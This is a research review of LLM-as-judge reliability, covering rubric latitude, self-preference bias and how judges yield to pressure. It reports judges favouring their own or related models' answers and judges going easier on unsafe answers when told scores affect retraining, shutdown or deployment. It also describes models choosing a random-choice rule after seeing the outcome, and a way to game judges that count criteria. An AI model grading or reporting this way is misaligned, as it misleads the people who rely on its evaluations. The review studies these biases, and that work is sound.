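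In the researchers' toxicity example, Mistral Small ranked second from bottom when they compared forced choices and top when they compared response sets. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked top under forced choice but was 30% worse than Mistral Small at matching human decisions. The original dataset recorded one choice per rater, so this example depends on the researchers' guess about what share of people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". In an analysis of five judges, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made better decisions than Mistral Small when that share was 20% or less, and worse ones when it was 30% or more.

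Of the three methods, response sets come closest to the definition of latitude as a range of scores. Their main weakness is that a grader may not notice readings other than their own. The Thai study didn't ask for response sets, but if it had, the strict examiner might well have listed only 0 and 1. Each examiner would then have reported little latitude, even though their lists together covered both ends of the scale. So it is safer to combine the response sets of several graders, preferably with different training, than to average the widths of their ranges.

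### Calculating the range from the weights

The third method doesn't need any graders, provided that the marks on each criterion are certain. Pan and colleagues developed it for comparisons between two answers. Give each criterion k a value x_k, which is +1 if the criterion favours answer A, −1 if it favours answer B and 0 if it favours neither. With weights w_k that add up to 1, A's lead over B is

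lead = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_d·x_d

where d is the number of criteria. Pan and colleagues calculate the smallest and largest lead that any permitted set of weights can produce. If both are above zero, A wins whichever weights the grader uses, and if both are below zero, B does. If the interval includes zero, the rubric doesn't determine a winner.

In the campus example, naming two options and mentioning cost favour A, while selecting one option and staying under the word limit favour B. Weighting 1 gives A a lead of 0.35 + 0.35 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.40, which is the earlier result of 0.70 to 0.30. Weighting 2 gives −0.40, so A loses by the same margin. If the rubric permits both weightings and everything between them, the interval runs from −0.40 to 0.40, and a grader can defend either winner. A's score can range from 0.30 to 0.70.

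The rubric's writer can settle this without fixing exact weights. Suppose the rubric also requires the first two criteria together to carry at least 60% of the weight. A's lead is now at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so A always wins, though its exact score still depends on the weights. If the rubric requires only that every criterion have some weight, the only answers certain to win are those that do at least as well as their rival on every criterion and better on at least one.

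Pan and colleagues applied this rule to HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared chatbots on four criteria and also picked an overall winner. The rule settled 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons, and the rest were conflicts or exact ties. Requiring every weight to be between 20% and 40% raised the figure only to 80.5%. These figures may understate how much weights matter, because someone who likes a chatbot may favour it on every criterion, which would hide conflicts.

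The calculation covers only the latitude from missing weights and takes the marks as given. In another dataset, MultiPref, four people compared chatbot answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and each also gave an overall preference. Pan and colleagues looked at 2,707 comparisons where the rule produced a winner both from a person's own marks and from the average marks of the other three. The winner contradicted the person's overall preference in 0.6% of cases when it was based on their own marks, and in 28.8% when it was based on the others' marks. No choice of weights could have changed any of these winners, so all the additional disagreement came from how people had marked the criteria.

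### How judges fill the gap

Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for cases where a judge names a winner that the rubric doesn't determine, without declaring the trade-off rule it used. They measure how often this happens with TradeoffBench, a set of paired answers to very simple questions, such as whether 66 or 11 is larger. Five criteria cover correctness, completeness, format, length and the use of a required word, and software can check all of them exactly. In 1,345 of the 4,200 pairs, some criteria favour one answer and some favour the other.

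Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, first judged the pairs under an ordinary prompt. It listed the criteria, and the models could choose either answer as better overall or call a tie. On a subset of 849 conflicts, they named a winner at least 96% of the time.

The main experiment was much stricter. The judges saw no questions or answers, only a list showing which answer each anonymous criterion favoured. They were instructed to return "underdetermined" for any conflict, and not to invent weights or priorities or choose the answer that won on more criteria. All six judges were correct on every pair without a conflict. On pairs with a conflict, they still chose a winner between 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) and 81% (GLM-4-9B) of the time.

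The researchers then swapped the labels of the two answers and ran the test again. Only about a quarter of the original choices stayed the same, so most depended on the order. In 766 of the conflicts, for example, GLM-4-9B picked the answer labelled A in both runs. The judges chose the same underlying answer both times in 577 cases, covering 282 different pairs. In all 577, they picked the answer that won on more criteria, although the instructions had prohibited this majority rule.

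Self-interest can't explain this result, because the judges had no text to recognise as their own and no author to please. Where the rubric left the choice open, they seem to have tended to count criteria and prefer the first answer. Unsupported choices under a loose rubric therefore don't show that a judge is favouring anyone.

A developer who knew that a judge counted criteria could exploit this even if the judge had no bias towards that developer. Under the majority rule, a wrong answer that is short, complete, well formatted and includes the required word would beat a correct answer that fails those four criteria.

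The main experiment also suggests that tight instructions are not enough. Its rule permitted only one verdict for each conflict, so it left no interpretive latitude, yet the six judge models often broke it. Elastic justification, by contrast, assumes a grader that stays within the rubric's limits.

Models that reason before answering did much better. Pan and colleagues tested three models with reasoning switched on, across every possible combination of results on the five criteria, and found 2 violations in 9,720 judgments of conflicts. Two of the three, Qwen3-8B and EXAONE-4.0-32B, were also in the main experiment, without reasoning. The reasoning models also got every pair without a conflict right, so they didn't avoid violations by refusing to decide.

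The results were less clear-cut when judges had to read the answers and mark the criteria themselves. With the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol never chose a winner in 400 presentations of a conflict, while Qwen3-8B did so 84 times. Without the rule, GPT-6.1-sol chose a winner 176 times. It explained its trade-off in 57 of those cases but not in the other 119 (the 29.8% mentioned earlier). The output format also changed, so the missing rule may not account for the whole difference. Still, a strong model that can follow a trade-off rule perfectly will often make one up if the rubric doesn't supply one.

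The explicit rule still left latitude on more realistic material. The researchers tested it on 23 pairs of chatbot answers from MultiPref for which all four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46. Neither model broke the rule, because they had marked helpfulness, truthfulness or harmlessness differently from the human raters, and their own marks showed no conflict. A rubric's writer can fix the trade-offs and still leave the judge free to decide the winner through the marks, so rewriting contested clauses is a separate job from setting weights.

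### Measuring latitude without measuring bias

A test of elastic justification has to measure latitude and favouritism separately, because disagreement between judges can come from either. Suppose two judges each add a point to their own answers on every criterion, vague or precise. They will disagree more about answers that one of them wrote than about answers from a third model. A researcher who measures latitude by disagreement will then tend to label a criterion "loose" if the test for it happened to include more of the judges' own answers. Favouritism will seem to increase with latitude, even though it was the same on every criterion. If both judges instead overrate the same model, they will agree, and the criterion will look tight.

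Response sets can fail in a similar way, since a judge biased toward its own answer may also list an inflated score for it as defensible. The weighting interval avoids this problem because it depends only on the rubric and the marks, but it can't detect vague words. For most rubrics, it is probably best to collect response sets from graders with no stake in any of the answers before measuring whether judges with a stake favour their own.

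## Do LLM judges favour their own answers more when criteria are vague?

Vague criteria don't seem to be the main reason that LLM judges favour their own answers. In the most detailed study, self-preference was strongest under criteria that weren't vague at all. Judges in the most direct test favoured their own answers both with and without a rubric.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 language models answer the prompts in three benchmarks, then grade the answers, including their own, one criterion at a time. In two of the benchmarks, IFEval and LiveCodeBench, a computer program can check every criterion. The third, HealthBench, has criteria that range from medical facts to tone. If vague criteria make it easier for judges to favour their own answers, self-preference should be highest on HealthBench.

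### The self-preference ratio

A judge that passes many of its own bad answers may just be lenient with every model. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues look only at criteria that an answer really fails, and count how often the judge marks them as met anyway. They then compare the judge's rate for its own answers with its rate for other models' answers:

self-preference ratio = share of its own failed criteria that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failed criteria that it passes

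The second share is an average over models from other families, because a judge might also favour other models in its own family. A ratio of 1 means that the judge is equally lenient with its own answers and those of unrelated models.

An accurate judge can have a very high ratio. Suppose judge X wrongly passes 4% of its own failed criteria and 0.5% of other models'. Its ratio is 8, although it catches 96% of its own failures. Judge Y wrongly passes 80% of its own failed criteria and 60% of other models'. Its ratio is only 1.33, but it favours itself by 20 percentage points, against 3.5 for X. Y's ratio couldn't exceed 1.67 even if it passed all its own failures. Only a judge that rarely passes other models' failures can reach a high ratio, so the raw rates matter too.

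### Three benchmarks

The table shows both for GPT-5, the judge with the highest ratio on all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What decides whether a criterion is met | Own failures GPT-5 passed | Unrelated models' failures GPT-5 passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | a program | 21.9% | 14.9% | 1.47 |
| LiveCodeBench | a program | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| HealthBench | a majority of five LLM judges | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 |

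IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". Eleven of the 12 judges wrongly passed their own failures more often than those of unrelated models, but the difference was statistically significant only for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 235B. The small differences are weaker evidence of fairness than they seem. Gemma 3 27B passed 95% of its own failures and 88% of unrelated models', a ratio of 1.08, and that ratio could not have exceeded 1.14 even if it had passed all of its own. GPT-5 failed only 32 criteria, so the 95% confidence interval for its ratio is wide, from 0.48 to 2.53.

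LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems with hidden unit tests, each of which runs the submitted code on a particular input and checks the output. Pombal and colleagues turned 5,685 of these tests into criteria. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it wrongly passed its own code on 128 of the 337 tests that the code had failed. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model also from OpenAI, came second with a ratio of about 6 (20% against 3.3%).

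The order changes if self-preference is measured in percentage points instead of as a ratio. Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of only 1.34, but it passed 78% of its own failures and 58% of unrelated models', a gap of 20 points compared with GPT-oss-120B's 17. GPT-5 comes first by either measure, with a gap of 36 points. Four of the 12 judges showed no significant self-preference on code.

On HealthBench, six judges were significantly more lenient with themselves than with unrelated models, four were significantly harsher, and two showed no clear difference. Pombal and colleagues also calculated the effect on models' overall scores. They took the difference between each judge's score for a model and the reference score, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all models so that general leniency would not count as self-preference. By this measure, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points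 out of 100, which could decide a ranking of leading models. The small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 extra points.

The HealthBench figures are less certain than the others because the reference is a vote among LLM judges. GPT-5 wrote the best answers according to that vote, and it may sometimes have been right about them when the majority was wrong, which would make its self-preference look stronger than it is. An error in the other direction comes from GPT-oss-120B, one of the five voters, which may share GPT-5's preferences. When Pombal and colleagues left it out, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

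### Which criteria produce more self-preference?

Comparing whole benchmarks is a crude way to study vagueness, since medical advice and computer code differ in many other ways. HealthBench allows a finer comparison because its criteria are labelled by axis and theme. The axis is the quality a criterion assesses, such as accuracy, communication quality or instruction following. The theme is the area it covers, such as emergency referrals or global health.

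Pombal and colleagues fitted a regression to 211,872 judgments. It estimates how much more each label raises the odds of an undeserved pass when a judge grades its own answer than when it grades other answers. An odds ratio of 1 means the label makes no difference to self-preference.

| Label | Odds ratio for self-preference | Clearly different from 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Theme: communication | 6.5 | yes |
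| Theme: emergency referrals | 2.2 | yes |
| Theme: global health | 2.1 | yes |
| Theme: complex responses | 1.5 | yes |
| Criterion describes a fault | 1.08 | yes |
| Axis: communication quality | 0.97 | no |
| Axis: instruction following | 0.95 | no |

The communication theme seems to fit the vagueness hypothesis, since people often disagree about whether an explanation suits its reader, but its estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from about 1.1 to 38. Instruction following also fits, because it is easier to verify and has the lowest estimate in the table. Emergency referrals don't fit well, because it is usually fairly plain whether an answer tells someone to go to hospital.

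The axes are the better test of vagueness because they describe what the judge has to assess. Communication quality should leave more room for interpretation than accuracy, the baseline axis in this regression. But judges favoured their own answers no more on communication quality than on accuracy, and the small difference between communication quality and instruction following could easily be chance. Self-preference therefore varies with the subject in this regression, but there is little sign that it varies with vagueness.

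Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference fell when they removed criteria on which the judges often disagreed. This is weak support for the hypothesis, because they used IFEval, where every criterion has a definite answer and disagreement comes from at least one judge's mistake rather than from vagueness. Favouritism itself also makes judges disagree, as noted earlier, so removing these criteria would lower self-preference somewhat even if vagueness had no effect.

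### Clear criteria, uncertain facts

The result for code is hard to explain if vague wording is the problem, because a unit test has no vague words and its outcome doesn't depend on who is grading.

The judges could not run the code, though, and had to predict the outcome of each test by reading the program. The criterion was therefore clear, but whether the code met it was uncertain. Elasticity in Schweitzer and Hsee's sense includes uncertain facts, so their version of the hypothesis might still hold. If it does, judges should show more self-preference on code that is hard to judge.

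Pombal and colleagues provide a way to check this. They grouped the answers by how accurately all 12 judges had marked them and calculated the ratio for each group.

| Average accuracy of all judges | GPT-5's ratio | GPT-oss-120B's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% (hard to judge) | 13.7 | 1.1 |
| 60–70% | 14.7 | 2.0 |
| 70–80% | 7.4 | 4.0 |
| 80–90% (easy to judge) | 0.0 | 7.4 |

GPT-5 behaves roughly as the hypothesis predicts. Its self-preference is high on hard answers, and on the easiest ones it passed none of its own failed tests. GPT-oss-120B shows the opposite trend. Both trends are uncertain because each group contains few failures. The interval for GPT-oss-120B's ratio in the last row runs from 1.3 to 21, and its ratio was 8.4 in a still harder group that the table leaves out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear trend, with ratios between 1.3 and 2.8.

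Some of the confusion may come from using a ratio. Suppose a judge passes 40% of its own failures and 20% of other models' when the code is hard to read, and 7% and 1% when it is easy. The ratio rises from 2 to 7 while the gap shrinks from 20 points to 6. Pombal and colleagues report only ratios for these groups, so GPT-oss-120B's rising ratio could hide a shrinking gap. The evidence from difficulty neither supports the hypothesis nor rules it out.

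A simpler explanation for the code results is that a model may repeat its own mistake when it judges. This requires neither a motive for favouring its own answers nor an excuse for doing so. Suppose a problem asks for a program that lists every bus arriving by 9:00, and a model misreads this as "before 9:00". Its program leaves out the 9:00 bus and fails a test. As the judge, the same model may misread the problem again and predict that the program will pass. It would still catch a different mistake in another model's program. This is the prior-belief account of bias applied to code.

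The results for related models suggest the same explanation. GPT-oss-120B was about 9 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code came from GPT-5 as when it came from an unrelated model. For its own code, the figure was 6. A bias towards its own answers wouldn't obviously make a judge even more lenient with a related model, but two models from the same developer could easily share misreadings.

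GPT-5's mistakes may also be harder to spot. About 65% of its failed tests were on answers that the judges collectively marked with less than 70% accuracy, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 separately with other strong models, using only tests that both models in each pair had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own code as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and about 12 times as likely to pass its own as Qwen 3 235B's. The difficulty of the tests therefore doesn't explain the bias. But GPT-5 could still be misreading the task in the same way when it writes the code and when it judges it, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons.

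Judges also seem to be more lenient with work they recognise as their own. Among the nine open-weight judges, the ratio on code was 1.88 for the judge's own answers when it identified them as its own and 0.72 when it didn't. This looks like favouritism, though a judge might also recognise a program because it solves the problem the way the judge would. On either explanation, supplying the missing facts would help a judge more than improving the wording of the criteria. That would fit the finding, described in a later section, that judges given a reference answer showed no same-family preference.

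### Biased or just bad at judging?

A sceptic could say that much of the research on self-preference has mistaken ordinary errors for bias. The dispute starts from *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes bias from justified self-preference. A strong model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. Chen and colleagues therefore used maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks, where they could check which answers were right, and had 11 models choose between their own answers and those of seven others.

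Most of the self-preference among strong models was legitimate. On maths problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time. Stronger models tended to favour their own wrong answers more than weaker models did, at least on maths and factual questions.

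That 86% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the judge would choose another model's wrong answer. A model that has failed a maths problem may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and would then choose many wrong answers even if it didn't favour its own. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measured how much less likely the judge was to vote for it than for its own.

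For example, when Qwen2.5-72B judged answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, it gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning on average. Other models' wrong answers to the same questions had about a 43% chance. Only the 19-point difference counts as self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this correction to reproductions of four earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues', using 16 models and nine datasets. It explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. In 44% of the experiments, self-preference disappeared or became negative.

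The remaining 10.4% was unevenly spread. The correction removed almost all of the self-preference in maths, 83% of it in translation, 79% in general instruction following and 68% in truthfulness. These figures fit the hypothesis that judges favour themselves more when quality is a matter of opinion, but two other results do not. On MMLU, where every question has one official answer, seven of 11 models kept a significant preference for their own wrong answers. On news summaries, which are much more subjective, both of the models tested ended up preferring other models' inferior summaries. In the subjective tasks, other language models judged which answer was worse, so some of the "inferior" answers may not have been inferior.

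The MMLU result is also evidence against the idea that judges only repeat their own misunderstandings. Roytburg and colleagues repeated their analysis using only models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge, and report consistent but less precise results. If a judge prefers its own explanation to another model's explanation of the same mistake, the mistake can't fully explain that preference. They suggest that a preference for certain styles of persuasion learned in training might help explain the result.

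This objection weakens Pombal and colleagues' finding less, because their ratio already compares how each judge treats its own failures with how it treats other models' failures. The comparison limited to tests that both models failed is close to what Roytburg and colleagues recommend, and GPT-5 still showed self-preference in it.

A preference for familiar text also persists when judges assess answers from related models instead of their own. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families choose between answers, none of which the judge had written. Each family's answers received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other judges. Controlling for which answer people preferred barely changed the estimate, but controlling for how predictable the text was to each judge reduced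 it by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that predictability causes the preference, but it would explain how a judge can favour models in its family without knowing which model wrote each answer.

### Loose criteria without familiar text

If familiar wording causes the bias, a loose rubric should be harmless when there is no wording to recognise. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. It gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, none of which they had written, and asked each to pick the 20 most useful for a single story. The models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on four very loose criteria: originality, dimensionality, coherence and tellability. The selections differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made one about half the time, against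 one in ten by chance.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher ratings on average. This was mostly because some models made better selections, which other judges also rated highly, and because two judges gave nearly everything the same few scores. After Chae and colleagues controlled for quality and severity and left out those two judges, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06. The judges were slightly harder on their own selections when rating originality.

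The bias appeared once the selections carried authorship labels. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled each selection either "your own selection" or "another language model", and half of the labels were false. All ten judges gave higher ratings to selections labelled as their own, by about 0.4 points on average, whether or not the label was true. The labels both raised scores for work presented as the judge's own and lowered them for work presented as another model's.

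These experiments show that loose criteria aren't enough to produce self-preference, but that it can still occur under them when a judge has another reason to treat an answer as its own. Chae and colleagues didn't repeat the labelling experiment with a tight rubric, such as one based on whether a selection contains at least five characters, so the results can't show whether looseness strengthened the labels' effect.

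### Changing the rubric and keeping the answers

Most of the comparisons so far are between different tasks. A better test is the four-way comparison described at the start of the report, with the same answers throughout.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, using eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked about patient care, then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. Ansari and colleagues measured self-preference by comparing the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. If a model ranks its own answer third and the others rank it fifth on average, the model's self-preference is 2 places.

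With a rubric of five criteria, self-preference averaged 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. On 100 of the questions, the judges also ranked the answers with no criteria, and self-preference persisted. Elastic justification predicts that self-preference should also grow without criteria, but its persistence alone doesn't show whether it grew.

The comparison is a weak test of that prediction because the rubric was very loose. One of its criteria was "How useful is the response for providing high-quality clinical care?", which judges scored from 0 to 5. The instructions also let them rank the answers in an order that didn't match their scores. A judge could therefore favour its own answers almost as freely with the rubric as without it. The result is good evidence that listing a few broad qualities doesn't get rid of self-preference, but it doesn't show whether specific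 criteria would.

Making the judge decide one quality at a time also reduces latitude, without changing the rubric's wording. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* after measuring self-preference in 20 models. They used pairs of answers that two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a 10-point scale. For each judge, they counted how often it chose its own answer from such a pair in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own.

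Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' and three were close to neutral. The results ranged from LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, which chose its own answer 74% of the time against 43% for the comparison, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which chose its own 19% of the time against 42%. Any theory that vague criteria give judges an excuse to favour themselves has to account for this spread, because the same vagueness also lets a judge mark its own work down.

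Yang and colleagues then took four of the judges with the strongest self-preference and had them choose the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity). The answer that won on most criteria won overall. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, and the judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat's self-preference fell by 69.9%, so the average fall for the other three must have been less than 20%.

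The cause of the improvement is unclear. The paper says the original method scored each answer separately, so the new one changed the format as well as splitting up the decision. Yet the starting figures are identical to those from the earlier experiment, in which judges chose directly between two answers. The change of format matters because, on IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges compared two answers than when they graded one at a time. They also found slightly more when judges saw one criterion at a time than when they saw all of them together, the opposite of what we would expect if splitting up a judgment reduced bias by itself.

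The benefit more plausibly comes from the majority vote. Each quality now counts for exactly one vote, so a judge can no longer let one strength of its own answer outweigh everything else, as it could under the old method. But the judge still interprets what each quality means, so a model that writes in bullet points may take "clarity" to mean bullet points.

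## Do judges bend more under pressure when a case is unclear?

When pressured, judges usually change more of their verdicts on unclear cases than on clear ones. This fits elastic justification, but it would also happen if pressure affected every case equally, because a near toss-up takes less pressure to overturn. The main experiments on pressure don't compare loose and tight versions of the same rubric, so they can't show how many of these changes better wording would prevent.

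### Telling the judge what is at stake

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether judges are more lenient when told how their scores will affect the model they are grading. They collected 1,520 answers and had three open-weight models (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-R1-32B and DeepSeek-V3) mark each one as safe or unsafe. Each judge graded the same answers under four conditions. In one, its only background instruction was to be a helpful assistant. In each of the other three, the researchers added a short message saying that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent removal from service, or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

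There were four kinds of answer. For a question about household chemicals, the safe answer warns people never to store bleach with ammonia. The borderline answer accurately describes how the two react but leaves out the warnings. The other two are a polite refusal and a clearly harmful answer with step-by-step instructions.

The table covers two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard. It averages the results over the three judges and the three messages.

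| Kind of answer | HarmBench: flagged unsafe with no message | Change with a message | WildGuard: flagged unsafe with no message | Change with a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 11.1% | −2.0 points | 3.1% | +0.2 points |
| Refusal | 0.7% | −0.6 points | 1.1% | +0.1 points |
| Borderline | 36.8% | −5.9 points | 39.8% | −1.3 points |
| Clearly harmful | 85.4% | −2.2 points | 77.6% | −0.8 points |

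The largest single fall on these benchmarks was for borderline HarmBench answers. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of them as unsafe with no message and 23.3% when high scores would lead to deployment. (The paper's abstract links this fall to threats of retraining or shutdown, but its tables show that it came from the promise of deployment.)

The effect was much weaker on WildGuard, where judges became more lenient in 16 of the 36 comparisons, became stricter in 13 and didn't change in seven. Some of these shifts are probably noise. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that rerunning a judge under identical conditions changed the outcome for 21.2% of prompts, though that judge was comparing two closely matched models. Random changes mostly cancel out over 150 answers, but Gupta and colleagues compared all three messages with the same baseline, so an unusually strict baseline would make every message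 seem to increase leniency. Noise is unlikely to explain everything, because five of the largest shifts were statistically significant.

A third benchmark, MT-Bench, consists of ordinary questions. DeepSeek-V3 flagged 73.8% of the flawed answers there as unsafe with no message and 61.3% with the promise of deployment, an even larger fall. It also flagged 55.0% of polite refusals with no message and 66.3% under the threat of shutdown. The grading prompt never defined "safe" or "unsafe", so the judge may have taken "unsafe" to mean something like "bad", which would explain why it flagged refusals at all. If so, the threat made it stricter about unhelpful answers.

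### Why borderline answers moved most

Suppose a judge gives each answer an internal danger score from 0 to 100 and flags every answer above 50. A message that lowers every score by 5 changes the verdict on answers between 50 and 55, but not on answers at 10 or 90. Verdicts on borderline answers would therefore change most often, even though the message lowered every score equally. Also, if the judge almost never flags an answer to begin with, its flag rate can't fall much.

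Odds, the share of answers flagged divided by the share not flagged, give a fairer comparison. On HarmBench, the messages lowered the odds of a flag by about 23% for borderline answers, 20% for safe answers and 16% for clearly harmful ones, so most of the difference between clear and unclear answers disappears. The odds also fell sharply in some clear cases. Qwen2.5-72B flagged 96% of the clearly harmful answers with no message and 92% under the threat of shutdown. That is a change of only six answers out of 150, but it doubled the number of harmful answers the judge missed and cut the odds of a flag by about half, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1's largest fall.

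The experiment also varied the answers while the rubric stayed fixed. The answers still differed in how much room they left for interpretation, since a grader can defend either verdict on the borderline bleach answer but not on a refusal. But the results can't show whether defining "unsafe" would have reduced the leniency. A researcher could test this by adding a definition that makes the bleach answer a clear failure, such as "unsafe if it describes a dangerous reaction without a warning", and repeating all four conditions.

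The motive is also hard to identify. Gupta and colleagues expected the threat of shutdown to produce more leniency than the threat of retraining, and the promise of deployment to make judges stricter, because a mistake could then affect millions of people. On borderline HarmBench answers, however, all three judges reacted less to the threat of shutdown than to the threat of retraining, and the promise of deployment also produced leniency. If the motive were to help the other model do well, the judges might be lenient under all three messages, but they should have reacted most to the threat of shutdown. Choosing a motive after seeing the results also raises the problem from the police chief studies, where a shift in either direction could count as bias.

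Gupta and colleagues suggest that any mention of consequences may trigger a tendency to avoid conflict, which models learn in training. They didn't test a message of similar length that mentioned no consequences, so the extra text might have had some effect.

They also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the messages, and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the bias. But their search terms included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which are ordinary words in a discussion of harmful content. Finding no matches at all is surprising, so the search may not have worked properly.

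### Choosing a rule after seeing the result

An experiment in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the design needed to test elastic justification, although it doesn't involve grading. The researchers asked models to choose at random between two weekend activities for a group of friends who couldn't agree. In separate conversations, each model had rated 100 such activities from 0 to 100, so the researchers knew which ones it preferred. They varied what the model could use to make its choice, while its preferences stayed the same.

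| What GPT-5.5 could use | Correlation between its ratings and how often it chose each activity |
|---|---|
| No tool | 0.82 |
| A clock reading | 0.53 |
| A coin flip | 0.14 |

A correlation near 0 would mean the model's preferences had no influence. The clock can work as well as a coin if the model chooses a rule in advance, for example that an even last digit means the first option. But GPT-5.5 often read the clock first and then chose a rule. Claude Opus 4.7 did the same when choosing between a hike, which it had rated 73, and a nightclub, which it had rated 20.5. In one run it decided that an even number meant the hike. In another, where that rule would have meant the nightclub, it used a different rule and picked the hike again. A coin leaves less room for this because the obvious convention is that heads means the first option.

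This is what Hsee's proposal predicts, and the comparison between the clock and the coin is the best evidence for it in language models so far. However, two Claude models showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting, and some models occasionally announced a rule and then changed it, so committing in advance doesn't always work. Betley and colleagues also couldn't rule out that models were choosing what they thought was best for the friends, which would be disobedient but not selfish.

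In a grading task from the same paper, coding agents picked the best of four answers from a file that credited each answer to a different model, although one model had written all of them. The agents favoured answers credited to more capable models. An instruction to load only the columns "appropriate for a fair, objective assessment" removed this bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. An instruction to load only the question and answer columns removed it in both. The more precise instruction worked better because it hid the labels, not because it clarified what counts as the best answer.

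### When the author objects

Pressure on a grader often comes from the author of the work. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions and collected cases where two models disagreed. Each model then saw the same rival answer either as a user's objection to its own answer or as one of two answers to judge side by side. Models accepted the rival answer more often when a user raised it as an objection. Casual objections, such as "Are you sure?" followed by another answer, swayed them more than formal critiques did.

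These questions had official answers, so the criterion wasn't vague, though the models may have been unsure of the facts. Similarly, *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that 14 judges often gave inflated scores to wrong maths solutions that contained persuasive language, such as flattery or appeals to authority.

Peer review leaves far more to the grader's judgment. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI referees on papers submitted to a machine learning conference and found that they gave way to confident rebuttals that offered no evidence. *ReviewerToo* (2025) found that AI reviewers performed worse after reading authors' rebuttals, possibly because they deferred too much. Human reviewers also change their scores after rebuttals, but *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that they were more likely to raise scores when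 authors supplied evidence than when the defence was vague.

The evidence on whether an author's status sways AI reviewers is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that AI referees favoured prestigious institutions. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found no such effect in two other models. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL, gave papers an average of 7.43 without author names, 7.44 with prestigious authors and 7.38 with less prestigious ones. Both studies concern reviewing, where criteria are usually loose, so loose criteria alone don't seem to make a judge defer to status.

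Generous grading can look like sycophancy but have another cause. In a live chat exam described in *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), an LLM judge updated each student's grade as the conversation went on. It gave the top grade too readily compared with a later regrade from the transcript. The researchers repeated the regrade with the model from the live exam and concluded that the difference came from the method of grading rather than the model. The live judge had given too much credit for points that students made only after detailed follow-up questions. When the two researchers regraded ten exams themselves, they also disagreed about how strictly to credit unprompted knowledge. The rubric seems to have left that open, which would allow a judge to grade generously even without sycophancy.

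### Which verdicts change

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models as judges on tasks such as deciding whether a reply was safe or whether an AI had written a text. The researchers challenged each verdict, and the table shows how often one challenge changed it.

| Challenge | Yes-or-no verdicts changed | Verdicts changed on a scale of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 0.5% |
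| Counterargument | 19.4% | 5.8% |
| Claimed expertise | 21.5% | 6.2% |
| Claim that three reviewers disagree | 32.3% | 22.0% |

For comparison, judges changed their verdicts 2–9% of the time when the researchers only repeated the question, added irrelevant text or reordered the arguments. On the finer scale, the study counted a change only when the score moved by at least two points or from the midpoint to an extreme, so a judge could soften a verdict from 4 to 3 and this would not count as a change. This may partly explain why the finer scale looks safer. After ten challenges that claimed a consensus, the two formats had similar rates of change, at 43.5% and 39.6%.

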